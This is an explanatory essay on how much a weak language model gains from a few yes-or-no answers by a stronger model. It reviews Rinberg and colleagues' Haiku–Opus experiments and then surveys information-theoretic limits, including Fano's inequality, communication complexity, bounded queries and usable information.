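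The cleanest test would ask ten questions in one batch, use Opus's own solution and have no judge. If the appendix describes the setup correctly, the main table already reports this test, and Opus's answers add about 2 points. But the main text describes a different setup, and if that description is right, nobody has run this test.

The averages of 26.6% and 22.0% also include some problems that Haiku had already solved, so they count keeping a right answer as a recovery. They cover every problem outside the "easy" category, which should mean only those that Haiku failed. The hardest category is supposed to contain problems that all three models failed. Opus solved 85 of the 90 AIME problems, so all three models can have failed at most five, yet the paper puts 17 in this category. Haiku's AIME score implies that it had solved 13 of those 17 on its first attempt.

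The follow-up runs seem to leave those problems out, because their 5.3% recovery on AIME matches 2 of the 38 problems that Haiku first got wrong. In these runs, without the reference answer, the self-answer control averaged 15.3% and the exchange with Opus 15.0% at the original passing score of 7. At a passing score of 9, the exchange with Opus was 1.8 points ahead.

### More questions, better questions and other models

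Rinberg and colleagues repeated the exchange with 100 questions instead of ten, and the gains were small and inconsistent. GSM8K improved from 23.3% to 27.6%, while MBPP fell from 37.9% to 35.6%. In total, Haiku fixed about 122 of the 557 problems, up from 118 with ten questions. The self-answer control improved more, from 107 to 117, so the advantage of Opus's answers over the control fell from 2 percentage points to less than 1.

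The failed exchanges suggest why. In these, Haiku often checks every step of a wrong approach. On one algebra problem, it asked about its factorization and the signs of each part, and Opus confirmed them all. The mistake was in how Haiku had set up the problem, which none of the questions covered, so more questions of this kind would not have found it.

In the other pattern, Haiku is too confused to ask about what is wrong. This was especially common in programming tasks. For example, Haiku asked whether a function should reject a negative radius and whether type hints (labels for the kind of data a function takes) would help. The replies may have been correct, but the bug was elsewhere.

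To measure the effect of better questions, the researchers had Opus write them, while a separate instance of Opus answered and Haiku still wrote the final solution. Recovery rose from 37.9% to 51.5% on MBPP and from 7.9% to 13.1% on HLE. It fell on number theory and GPQA, but those sets together have only 27 problems. Overall, Haiku fixed about 141 of the 557 problems. Replacing Haiku's answers with Opus's had added 11 recoveries, and replacing its questions as well added another 23.

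But Opus's questions contain information that the ten-bit count leaves out. Haiku can't work out what a stronger model will ask, so the questions have to be sent. They can also reveal the solution. If Opus asks "Does your loop skip the last item?", Haiku knows where to look before it gets a reply. Sending Opus's questions would probably take hundreds of bits, since the compressed transcripts took about 720 bits each in a test with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the weak model. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calls the set-up with Opus's questions unrealistic and uses it to estimate what a better questioner might achieve.

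Rinberg and colleagues also tried other weak models, including GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For GPT-OSS, Opus's answers led to higher recovery than the self-answer control on all seven benchmarks tested, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. These gains were more consistent than Haiku's but no larger overall. The largest was on HLE, where recovery rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. On AIME, recovery was 13.7% when Opus also wrote the questions and 6.8% when GPT-OSS wrote them.

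With the older Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Opus, the average advantage was 0.9 points. It was positive on three benchmarks, negative on four and zero on AIME, where Haiku solved none of 87 problems with either set of answers. Opus could solve nearly half of the full AIME set, so a lack of ability in Opus doesn't explain Haiku's result.

The paper's second version still uses Claude 4.5 for its main results, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. The outcome is hard to predict because a better questioner should gain more from Opus's answers, but it would also be better at finding its own mistakes, which would raise the control result too.

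### Right answers that turn wrong

In real use, Haiku's wrong answers wouldn't be marked in advance, so the exchange would also run on problems Haiku had already solved. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on problems that all three Claude models had solved, using the version of the exchange with the judge. The share of Haiku's right answers that became wrong was 0% on GSM8K, 0.7% on MBPP, 4.7% on number theory, 7.3% on algebra, 10.9% on GPQA, 11.3% on geometry, 69% on AIME and 83% on HLE.

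The last two figures mostly reflect how inconsistent Haiku is, since solving the problems again turned 59% and 83% of the right answers wrong. The self-answer control lost at least as many right answers as the exchange with Opus on every benchmark except HLE, so Opus's replies don't seem to cause the losses. The researchers didn't measure plain repeats on the other six benchmarks, so some of the 11.3% on geometry may be ordinary inconsistency, and some may come from making Haiku question a correct solution.

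These losses can outweigh the gains. All three models solved about 289 of the geometry problems, and at a loss rate of 11.3% Haiku would lose about 33 of those right answers. In the main runs, it gained 19 on the problems that only Opus could help with. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the exchange, and it leaves out any gains on problems that Opus had also failed. On GSM8K, however, Haiku fixed about 26 problems and lost none of the 150 right answers tested.

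The judge didn't prevent the losses. On AIME, it let 41 exchanges run to the end. Haiku had started with the right answer in seven of them, and finished with the right answer in one. The judge could stop or continue an exchange, but it couldn't restore an earlier solution. A simple fix would be to use one bit to check whether Haiku's first answer matches Opus's, and keep that answer if it does. This would have protected most of the right answers in the test, because Opus had solved all of those problems.

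### Sending the answer itself

On AIME, Opus could have used the ten bits to send its final answer. It had solved all 34 AIME problems in the main table, so this would have recovered all of them, while the ten-question exchange recovered 6.9%, or about two. Over the full set of 90 problems, sending answers would have raised Haiku's score from 57.8% to 94.4%, matching Opus's.

Other benchmarks also have answers short enough to send directly in ten bits. On GPQA, sending the two-bit answer would have recovered all 15 problems instead of six. Many GSM8K answers are whole numbers small enough to fit in ten bits. Rinberg and colleagues advise against relying on the GPQA result because its answers are so short, but they don't compare the yes-or-no exchange with sending the answer on AIME, where the difference is greatest.

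They tried a related method, in which Haiku writes several solutions and Opus picks the best. Choosing among N solutions takes log₂ N bits, so ten bits could select one of 1,024. They report that this made the responses much longer, which cancelled out the savings, though they think better engineering might solve that. The method also can't help if none of Haiku's solutions is right.

Sending the answer works less well when the answer is long. An MBPP answer is a program, and Opus's replies there averaged 164 tokens, or about 230 bits at the 1.4 bits per token that compressed chat text needs. Ten well-chosen questions should be most useful here, because the weak model can write most of the program and may need help with only one decision. So far, when Haiku asks the questions, the measured benefit on MBPP is less than one problem out of 44.

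A bare answer also leaves out much that a user might want. If Opus sends only "738", Haiku has no explanation of why c cancels out or how to find the 18 pairs. It could try to write a solution that ends in 738, but the argument might be convincing and still contain a false step. Haiku would be no better prepared for the next problem of the same kind, and it would have no way to identify the five AIME problems that Opus got wrong.

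Replies about individual steps could help with all of this, because the weak model learns from them which parts of its reasoning to keep. Rinberg and colleagues graded only final answers, so their results don't show whether such replies help. They clearly didn't in the AIME transcript, where Opus rejected the correct claim about c. If Haiku had believed that reply, it would have understood the problem less well than before.

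A fairer comparison would give each method ten bits. In one group, Haiku would receive Opus's answer and write a solution that reaches it. In the other, it would receive ten replies to its own questions. Graders would mark the reasoning as well as the final answer, and Haiku would attempt a second problem that needs the same method, without help.

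## What does a limit on bits rule out?

Opus's ten answers added little to what Haiku achieved alone, but that result may be specific to those two models and Haiku's questions. Other limits apply to any pair of models, however capable the strong one is. They follow from counting and basic probability, and most can be proved in a few lines.

### Ten answers, 1,024 endings

Suppose the weak model is deterministic, so the same problem and the same replies always lead to the same output. For a given problem, its first question is always the same. The yes-or-no reply leads to at most two possible second questions, and the next reply to at most four third questions. After k replies there are at most 2^k possible transcripts, and each leads to one output. With ten replies, the weak model can produce at most 1,024 different outputs for that problem.

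The problem and the weak model determine these 1,024 possible outputs before the strong model sends anything, and the strong model's replies only select one. If none of them is right, no answerer can help. If the strong model can also reply "unknown", the limit for ten replies rises to 3^10, or 59,049, transcripts. A refusal or a noticeable delay also counts as another possible reply if the weak model reacts to it.

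Suppose the hidden solution is one of N equally likely candidates. The weak model's possible outputs can match at most 2^k of them, so its chance of success is at most 2^k/N. If the weak model has no idea what the first five decimal places of √17 are, there are 100,000 candidates, and ten bits give it at most about a 1% chance. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024, so the limit rules nothing out.

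A weak model that samples its words at random can produce more than 1,024 outputs over many runs. But in any single run, the random numbers are fixed and there are at most 1,024 outputs to choose from, so the limit on its chance of success stays the same.

### Information about a hidden solution

Counting transcripts ignores the possibility that some replies are noisy or easy to predict. Mutual information takes both into account. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-SEARCH*, use it to limit what a model can learn in a game where it tries to rediscover a published paper's idea by asking questions. Let S be the hidden solution, P the problem and R the record of T questions and answers, with each answer drawn from a set 𝒜 of possible replies. Then

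$$I(S; R \mid P) \le T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$$

For k yes-or-no answers, the limit is k bits. The proof sums the information about S that each question and answer adds to the record so far. A question adds nothing new, because the weak model wrote it using only the problem and the earlier replies. An answer can't reveal more than its own entropy, which is at most log₂|𝒜|. In *RE-SEARCH* the answerer could also reply "unknown", so each reply could carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and 100 replies up to about 158 bits.

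The proof requires that the questions carry no hidden information about the solution. That condition fails if a strong model that knows the solution writes the questions, as Opus did in one version of the ten-question exchange. Information in background material prepared by someone who knows the solution must also be counted separately. In some games, Gao and colleagues gave the questioner a survey of possible approaches that named the paper's core idea, and they added the survey's information to the limit.

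The limit applies to the average, so a single reply can sometimes reveal much more than one bit. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally likely and the weak model asks "Is it 738?" A "yes" would give it about 10 bits. But the chance of a "yes" is only 1 in 1,000, and a "no" gives it almost nothing, so the question yields about 0.011 bits on average.

### Answers the weak model can predict

The same proof gives a lower limit when the weak model can partly predict the answers. Each answer is then worth at most its entropy given what the weak model already knows. If "yes" has probability p, that entropy is

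$$h_2(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

With p = 0.8, a "yes" carries 0.32 bits and a "no" carries 2.32, for an average of 0.72 bits per answer. Ten answers therefore carry about 7.2 bits, or less if the earlier answers make the later ones easier to predict. At p = 0.99, ten answers carry only about 0.8 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues describe the saving from coding such answers as essentially free, because one extra bit can tell the receiver to ignore the weak model's forecasts when they are badly wrong. But for a single exchange, that extra bit and the coder's rounding could use up most of the 2.8 bits saved. The saving is more useful when the strong model codes many exchanges together.

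### Replacing the answers with coin flips

Someone could also leave the strong model out, toss a coin for each reply and let the weak model carry on as if the replies were real. This works at least 2^−k times as often as using the true answers:

$$P(\text{success with coin flips}) \ge 2^{-k} \, P(\text{success with true answers})$$

To prove this, we fix the problem and the weak model's random numbers. The strong model's replies are then one particular sequence of k answers. Each coin flip matches the next reply with probability 1/2, so all k match with probability 2^−k. When they do, the weak model receives the same transcript and produces the same output as it would with the strong model. Other sequences may also lead to a correct output, so the formula gives a lower bound. Averaging over the weak model's random numbers completes the proof.

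Ten bits from the stronger model can multiply the weak model's chance of success by at most 1,024. If the weak model would succeed one time in a billion with coin flips in place of the stronger model's answers, ten real yes-or-no answers can't raise that chance above about one in a million. On an easier problem, where it would succeed one time in a hundred with coin flips, the limit rules out nothing, because 1,024 times that chance is more than 100%.

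A similar bound covers a receiver that makes the best possible use of the message, instead of one particular weak model. It appears in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a cryptography paper on making keys from fingerprints and other noisy data. Before the message, the receiver's best guess s is right with probability max P(s). Afterwards, its average chance of guessing right is

$$\sum_m \max_s P(s, m) \le \sum_m \max_s P(s) = 2^k \max_s P(s)$$

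where the sum runs over the 2^k possible messages. The proof doesn't depend on whether the guess is a good thing, so a dishonest strong model can't raise the chance of a particular harmful output by more than the same factor.

*Fuzzy Extractors* also explains why the bound averages the receiver's chances of guessing the secret rather than the number of bits the receiver lacks. Suppose a message reveals all of a 1,000-bit secret half the time and nothing the rest of the time. The receiver lacks 500 bits on average, and a 500-bit secret would be hopeless to guess, but this receiver guesses right slightly more than half the time.

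### 1,024 runs in place of ten bits

If a program can check the outputs, the user can replace the strong model's answers with computation. The user runs the weak model on all 1,024 possible sequences of replies and tests each output. If the true answers would have led to a correct output, one of the runs will produce it. Trying every sequence works better than choosing them at random, since 1,024 random tries have only about a 63% chance of including the right one.

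This method would suit the MBPP programming tasks, which a program already grades. When Haiku writes its ten questions in one batch, it can keep the same first attempt and questions and repeat only the final revision. The tests need to be reliable, because if one wrong program in a thousand passes them by luck, 1,024 wrong programs have about a 64% chance of including one that passes.

Each extra bit doubles the number of runs needed to try every sequence of answers. Twenty bits take about a million runs and 100 bits take about 10^30, so long exchanges can't be replaced this way. But if the weak model can predict most of the answers, it can try the likely sequences first. A single run that assumed ten yeses could have reproduced the 31% of Haiku's recoveries in which Opus never said no. Adding every sequence with one or two noes brings the total to 56 runs, which could have covered about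 two thirds of the recoveries, assuming that Opus corrected each misconception with a single "no".

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) extends the coin-flip argument to multiple-choice questions with unequal odds. The weak model assigns a probability to every possible answer before the strong model picks one, and a picked answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits. If the picked answers total K bits, a weak model that instead draws answers at random from those probabilities succeeds with probability at least 2^−K. When K varies between runs, the bound is the average of 2^−K.

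In the paper's simplified example, the weak model tries to find the design of ResNet, a well-known image-recognition network. It gives computer vision a 30% chance of being the right field, so specifying that choice takes 1.74 bits. Three choices take 7.38 bits in total, so the model would reach the idea without help at least once in about 170 tries.

Real papers took far more bits. For the core ideas of 87 recent deep-learning papers, the lowest median was 69.9 bits, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 asking the questions. That corresponds to a chance of about 9 in 10^22 of producing the idea without help. Using ten fewer bits per paper would cut the upper limit on the number of unaided tries needed by a factor of about 1,000. Wen and colleagues point out that these odds are for one particular idea, so they don't mean that the model can't come up with good ideas on its own.

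### Average budgets and Fano's inequality

The 1% limit for the digits of √17 assumes a hard cap of ten bits per exchange. A limit of ten bits *on average* allows much higher accuracy. The strong model could send all five digits, which take 17 bits in total, in 53% of exchanges and no digits in the rest. It would also send one bit in every exchange to indicate whether the digits follow, so the average is 1 + 0.53 × 17, or about ten bits. The weak model then gets the digits right at least 53% of the time.

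Fano's inequality limits success in such cases. Let X be the hidden solution, with |𝒳| possible values, Y what the receiver gets, and Pₑ the probability that the receiver's guess is wrong. Then

$$h_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(|\mathcal{X}| - 1) \ge H(X \mid Y)$$

The right-hand side is the receiver's remaining uncertainty. The left-hand side is the most uncertainty the receiver can have at that error rate. It is the sum of the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong and the uncertainty about which other candidate is right when the guess is wrong. If much uncertainty remains, the receiver must often be wrong.

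For the √17 digits, the initial uncertainty about X is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. A message that averages ten bits, including any bits used to mark its end, leaves at least 6.6 bits of uncertainty. The inequality then requires Pₑ to be at least 0.34, so no scheme that averages ten bits can succeed more than about 66% of the time.

The marker at the end has to count because a message's length can also carry information. The 1,024 shortest strings of ones and zeros, including the empty one, average only about 8 digits. A receiver that can see where each message stops without a marker can tell them all apart, so it gets 10 bits of information from about 8 digits on average. For this case, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general lower limit on the average length needed to convey I bits of information. The limit is I − log₂(I + 1) − log₂ e, which is about 5.1 digits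 for I = 10.

Under a hard cap, Fano's inequality is much weaker than the simple count, allowing 66% where the count allows 1%. It uses only the amount of information and the number of candidates, and no formula can give a tighter limit from those two quantities alone. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that Fano's limit is exact when every output has the same error rate and the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other candidates.

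*Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime* (2026) calls the inequality the most common tool for proving that no code can beat a channel's limit. It also derives a version for single sequences with no known probabilities. This version replaces the remaining uncertainty with the compressed size of one sequence given another. It could suit a written solution, because nobody can state a full set of probabilities for one.

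Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, use Fano's inequality to find the fewest tokens that language-model agents must generate. The information needed for an error rate δ is at least

$$H(Y) - h_2(\delta) - \delta \log_2(|\mathcal{Y}| - 1)$$

where Y is now the right answer and 𝒴 the set of possible answers. Dividing this by the most information one token can reveal gives the minimum average number of tokens. For an AIME problem with 1,000 equally likely answers and a target of 90% accuracy, the calculation is 9.97 − 0.47 − 1.00 = 8.5 bits. That means at least 8.5 yes-or-no answers on average, or about six tokens if none reveals more than 1.4 bits.

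In their experiments, Qwen3-32B, an open model, used about 2,000 tokens per AIME problem even with the compact symbolic languages that the models invented. Models need most of those tokens to work out the answer, and the bound covers only the bits needed to communicate it. The probabilities in the formula have to be the weak model's own, as with entropy in general.

### When the receiver already has a rough answer

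Often the weak model needs only an approximate result and already has some idea of it. Rate-distortion theory describes the fewest bits needed to keep the average error, called the distortion, below a chosen level. He et al. apply it to their summarising models, defining distortion as one minus accuracy. They expect more information to lower the distortion only to a floor, because the model reading the summary still makes some errors.

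In 1976, Wyner and Ziv extended the theory to a receiver with related information that the sender doesn't have. Suppose Haiku needs the length of the paper fold to the nearest inch and already has an estimate accurate to within 3 inches. Opus has the length, 11.2 inches, but not the estimate. It rounds the length to 11, divides by 8 and sends the remainder, 3, in three bits.

Haiku then picks the number closest to its estimate from the whole numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8 (3, 11, 19 and so on). If it had estimated 9 inches, it picks 11. Three bits are enough however long the fold might be. A better estimate reduces the number of bits needed, so an estimate within 1 inch needs only two. More precision increases it, and finding the length to the nearest half inch takes four.

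In general, let X be what the sender knows, Y what the receiver already has, and U a description of X that is good enough when combined with Y. The fewest bits for distortion D are

$$R(D) = \min_U \, [\, I(X; U) - I(Y; U) \,]$$

In the example, U is the rounded length. The first term is how many bits it takes to send U to someone with no estimate, and the second is how many of those bits Haiku's estimate already supplies.

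The sender may lose nothing by not seeing the receiver's information. According to TU Berlin's *Rate-Distortion with Side Information (Wyner-Ziv)*, this is true for quantities that follow a bell curve when distortion is measured as squared error. In other cases, the sender can lose something. The result matters for the ten-question exchange because, in its pseudocode, Opus answers without seeing Haiku's attempt.

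The same idea can correct a draft with very few bits. Suppose a solution consists of 1,023 yes-or-no decisions and the weak model's draft has at most one of them wrong. The weak model numbers the decisions from 1 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. For each digit position, it asks the strong model whether the correct solution has an odd number of yeses among the decisions whose number has a 1 in that position. It then works out the same ten answers from its own draft. Writing a 1 for each position where the answers differ and a 0 where they match gives the number of the wrong decision in binary, or zero if there is no error. Ten bits are enough to find and fix the error without the strong model seeing the draft.

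Both schemes fail without warning if the draft is worse than the weak model assumed. If Haiku had estimated 5 inches, it would have chosen 3 instead of 11. If two of the 1,023 decisions are wrong, the ten bits identify a third, correct decision as the error, and changing it leaves three mistakes. The general formula applies to long runs of similar items with known probabilities, so a single short exchange may need more bits.

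### A large enough budget can still be wasted

All of these results limit what a budget of bits can achieve, but none guarantees that two models will come close to the limit. Opus's ten answers could have multiplied a small chance of success by up to 1,024, but Haiku's overall recovery rate was only about 1.1 times its rate with its own answers.

An accurate message can carry no information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents that must decide whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it sees. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help them decide, but they could settle the question by exchanging the connector types, which takes one bit each.

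In a harder version with several specifications to compare, a formula that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right. When the agents passed on the specifications themselves, a language model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had calculated their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from what they sent.

In another test, one agent held a table of yes-or-no entries and another knew which entry it needed. Asking for that entry first should have made the task easy, but Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, left the request out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 right, compared with 37 when the agent with the table sent as many entries as would fit.

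A model can have all the information it needs and still need more computation to use it. Chu and Shen gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a full table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, along with the number of the entry it needed. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. With the same prompts and eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25 correctly.

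## When can a few bits be worth a great deal?

A few bits can achieve far more than their number suggests, although two models can also waste a large number of them. The value of a bit depends on the question it answers and on what the receiver can work out alone. In some extreme cases from mathematics, we can count exactly how much each bit saves.

### A league of 1,024 teams

In 1990 the information theorist Alon Orlitsky published a puzzle about a sports league. *Alice and Bob Communication Complexity and Privacy under dependent inputs* (Rajsbaum, 2021) works through it. The league has 1,024 teams. Bob knows which two teams played a match, and Alice knows only which team won. Bob wants to learn the winner.

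If only Alice can send a message, she needs ten bits. Any two teams could have met, so each possible winner needs its own message. If Alice sent the same message for Mexico and France, Bob couldn't tell who won when those two played each other. Alon and Orlitsky's *Repeated Communication and Ramsey Graphs* gives the general rule that two values need different messages whenever the receiver might have to choose between them.

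Five bits are enough if Bob sends a message first. Alice and Bob give every team a ten-digit binary number in advance. Suppose Bob's two teams are 0010010100 and 0010110101. He looks for the first position where the numbers differ, which is the fifth, and sends "5" to Alice. That takes four bits, because there are ten positions. Alice replies with the winner's fifth digit, which takes one bit, and Bob knows who won.

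With t teams, a single message takes ⌈log₂ t⌉ bits and the two-message exchange takes ⌈log₂ log₂ t⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a league of about a million teams, the single message takes 20 bits and the exchange takes 6. Orlitsky also proved that if a single message needs C bits, any conversation that does the same job needs at least ⌈log₂ C⌉ + 1 bits in total, which is 5 for C = 10, so no exchange can save more than this one does.

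The limit exists because one long message can replace any conversation. Suppose a conversation takes L bits. There are 2^L possible conversations of that length, and Alice can work out which are consistent with what she knows. She could send Bob a yes or no for each, and he would pick the one that also fits his own information. A single message therefore never needs more than 2^L bits. A more careful argument gives the extra bit in Orlitsky's limit.

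Alice's one bit is useful because Bob has already narrowed the winner down to two teams and asks about a difference between them. A question chosen without looking at the two teams, such as "Is the winner's last digit a 1?", would separate them only about half the time. The reply also stays within the limit on how much one bit can help a guesser, since Bob could have been right half the time by tossing a coin.

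The total falls from ten bits to five if we count Bob's question, and to one if we don't. In *Energy Conscious Interactive Communication for Sensor Networks*, Agnihotri and Nuggehalli have reason to count mainly the replies, because their sensors run on small batteries while the base station that asks the questions has plenty of power. They also point out that the puzzle depends on how Alice heard the result. If the radio had said that "the first team" won, instead of naming it, she could have sent one bit without any question from Bob.

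Conversation saves far fewer bits when the two sides are equally uncertain about each other's information, as with two versions of the same file. According to Rajsbaum, a single message then needs at most about twice as many bits as the best conversation. The uncertainty was also equal in the example of the draft solution with one wrong decision out of 1,023, and the ten questions that corrected the draft didn't have to depend on it.

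Sending several answers together can also save bits. Alon and Orlitsky describe five countries arranged in a circle, numbered 0 to 4, where only neighbours have border disputes. Bob knows which two countries had a dispute, and Alice knows which of them won. To tell Bob the winner of any one dispute, Alice needs three possible messages, which take two bits, so sending the winners of two disputes separately takes four bits. If she sends both winners together, she needs only five possible messages, which take three bits. She subtracts twice the first winner's number from the second winner's and sends the remainder after dividing by 5. Each of the four pairs of winners Bob considers possible gives a different remainder, so he can identify the winners. In more extreme examples, a single case needs arbitrarily many bits, while a long series needs only about one bit per case.

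### Ten answers about 1,023 programs

Bob had to do almost no computation in the league problem. In other cases, a few bits are valuable because the receiver can use them to direct a large amount of computation.

Every computer program either halts or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell which. The question can be as hard as any in mathematics. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and halt when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

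Suppose we have 1,023 programs and want to know which of them halt. We can put yes-or-no questions to someone who knows and answers truthfully, called an oracle in computability theory. We could ask about each program in turn, but ten questions are enough, as Gasarch explains in *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries*. Beigel, Hay and Owings each discovered the method in the early 1980s.

The ten questions establish how many of the programs halt. There are 1,024 possible counts, from 0 to 1,023, so we start by asking whether at least 512 halt and keep halving the range. Each question can be turned into a question about whether a single program halts. For the first, we write a new program that runs all 1,023 side by side and halts once 512 of them have halted.

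Suppose the count is 783. We run all 1,023 programs side by side until 783 have stopped, and then we know that the other 240 never will. With ten bits, we have determined whether each of the 1,023 programs stops, which no program could have done for all of them without help.

This doesn't break the rule that ten replies can select only one of 1,024 outputs. The programs that halt do so in some order, which the computer finds by running them. The only possible outputs are therefore "none of them halts", "only the first to stop halts", "only the first two to stop halt", and so on. The oracle's replies only have to give the number that halt.

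We know that the 783rd program will eventually stop, but the wait could easily be longer than the age of the universe. No formula can give a safe upper limit on how long it will take. If one could, we could run every program for that long and see which had stopped without using the oracle, which Turing proved impossible.

The method also works only if every answer is true. If the oracle wrongly says that at least 784 programs halt and answers the other questions truthfully, we get a count of 784 and wait forever for one more program to stop. We can never tell that the count is wrong, because a very slow program looks the same as one that never halts.

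A count that is too low gives a wrong answer instead. If the oracle falsely denies that at least 512 programs halt, the remaining truthful answers lead to a count of 511. We stop after the 511th program halts and wrongly conclude that 272 others never halt. We would notice the mistake only if we kept the programs running and saw another one halt.

Gasarch proves that if a method must always finish, even when the answers are false, it needs n questions for n programs. Ten questions then settle only ten programs, so the entire saving is lost. Even with a truthful oracle, we watch only 783 programs stop. Our only evidence that the other 240 never stop is the oracle's answers.

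It also matters whether the questions are asked one at a time or all at once. Gasarch shows that even 999 questions sent in one batch can't determine which of 1,000 programs halt if each question asks only whether some program halts. Ten questions in a batch can be enough if the oracle also answers other kinds, such as "Is the third binary digit of the number of halting programs a 1?"

Ten answers cannot settle which of 1,024 programs halt, whatever the questions, and some problems allow no saving. In *Terse, superterse, and verbose sets*, Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues call a problem verbose if n questions can settle 2ⁿ − 1 cases, as with halting. They call it superterse if n cases always take n questions, no matter what kind of question the oracle answers, and they prove that superterse problems exist.

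### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Here, as in the paper-folding problem, Shannon's measure doesn't count the work of getting from a question to its answer. By that measure, the ten answers give no information to someone who already has the 1,023 programs, and a proof gives none to someone who already knows the axioms.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write the receiver's limits into the definition. They start with a set 𝒱 of the prediction methods that the receiver is able to use. Each method f takes some side information x, or nothing (written ∅), and assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown Y. The receiver's uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method available:

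$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information in X about Y is the amount by which X reduces that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, these formulas give Shannon's entropy and mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the receiver can always ignore X, so usable information is never negative on average.

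Suppose a weak model has to judge whether mathematical statements are true, and half of them are. From a statement alone it can only guess, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. Given a short hint as well, it assigns 90% probability to one verdict and is right nine times out of ten, which reduces its uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The statement and hint together therefore contain 0.53 bits of usable information for this model. A reasoner with unlimited computation would get the full bit from the statement and nothing more from the hint.

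Computation on a message can increase the usable information it contains about something else. In Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality rules out such an increase. Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. Suppose an intercepted, encrypted message gives one of four equally likely dates for an attack. By Shannon's measure, it contains 2 bits about the date, because unlimited computation could decode it. For someone who can't break the code, it contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it raises that to 2 bits. A strong model can therefore give a weak one usable information by processing what the weak model already has.

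We can also estimate usable information from examples. Xu and colleagues show that, for typical sets of prediction methods, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Researchers could estimate what ten answers are worth to a weak model by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the correct solutions with and without those answers. This should be practical for multiple-choice questions but much harder for written solutions, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways.

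*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the information can be negative in a single case. If a false reply lowers the probability that a model assigns to the right answer from 50% to 10%, the model loses about 2.3 bits.

Usable information always concerns one particular unknown, Y, so it doesn't measure whether the receiver learned something it could use on other problems. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure that comes closer to doing so, called epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity). Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

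Formally, consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T. Let |P| be the program's length in bits. The best program P* gives the shortest total description, made up of the program and whatever it fails to predict:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Epiplexity is the length of P*, and time-bounded entropy is the second term evaluated at P*. Very repetitive computer code is low in both, since a short program predicts it almost perfectly. Well-encrypted text has high time-bounded entropy but hardly any epiplexity, because an observer without the key finds no pattern to learn.

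Epiplexity helps explain how programs can learn from data that contain no new information in Shannon's sense. The rules of a board game determine which moves are best, yet a program can become a strong player by practising against itself. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulator of market crashes. A risk model can learn from the simulated prices because it has to discover the patterns for itself. If it also has the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse.

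A ten-bit message has at most about ten bits of epiplexity, plus a small overhead, because a program can simply contain the message. If the message achieves much more than that, the rest has to come from the receiver's knowledge or computation. Epiplexity also doesn't measure relevance. A long message could teach a weak model a great deal of structure and still be useless for the problem the model is working on.

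### How long does it take two people to agree?

Often both sides have some evidence but neither has the full answer. Telling each other everything they know might take far too long, but in 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that suggests a shortcut. It concerns two Bayesians, people who update their probabilities perfectly on new evidence, who had the same probabilities before either saw any evidence (a common prior). If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal.

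Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long the conversation takes. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that it could be absurdly long, and proved the opposite. Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of rain, and each updates on what the other has just announced. Their estimates come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

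$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To be within 0.25 of each other with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate. If rain has a 50% chance and Alice knows nothing more, she always announces 0.5, and the average square is 0.25. If she knows whether it will rain, she announces 0 or 1, and the average square is 0.5. Better-informed estimates have a higher average square. Until Alice and Bob agree to the required degree, every message raises the average square by more than δε². It can't exceed 1, so the number of messages is limited.

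The limit doesn't depend on how much Alice and Bob know, so 64 messages would be enough even if they had each read a thousand books about the weather. An exact estimate might take many digits to send, but Aaronson shows that two-bit messages also work. Alice compares her estimate with that of an imaginary listener who shares the prior and hears the conversation but has no private evidence. She then sends "high", "low" or "medium". The proven limit is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but it is 3,072 times larger, which makes it 196,608 messages in the same example. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

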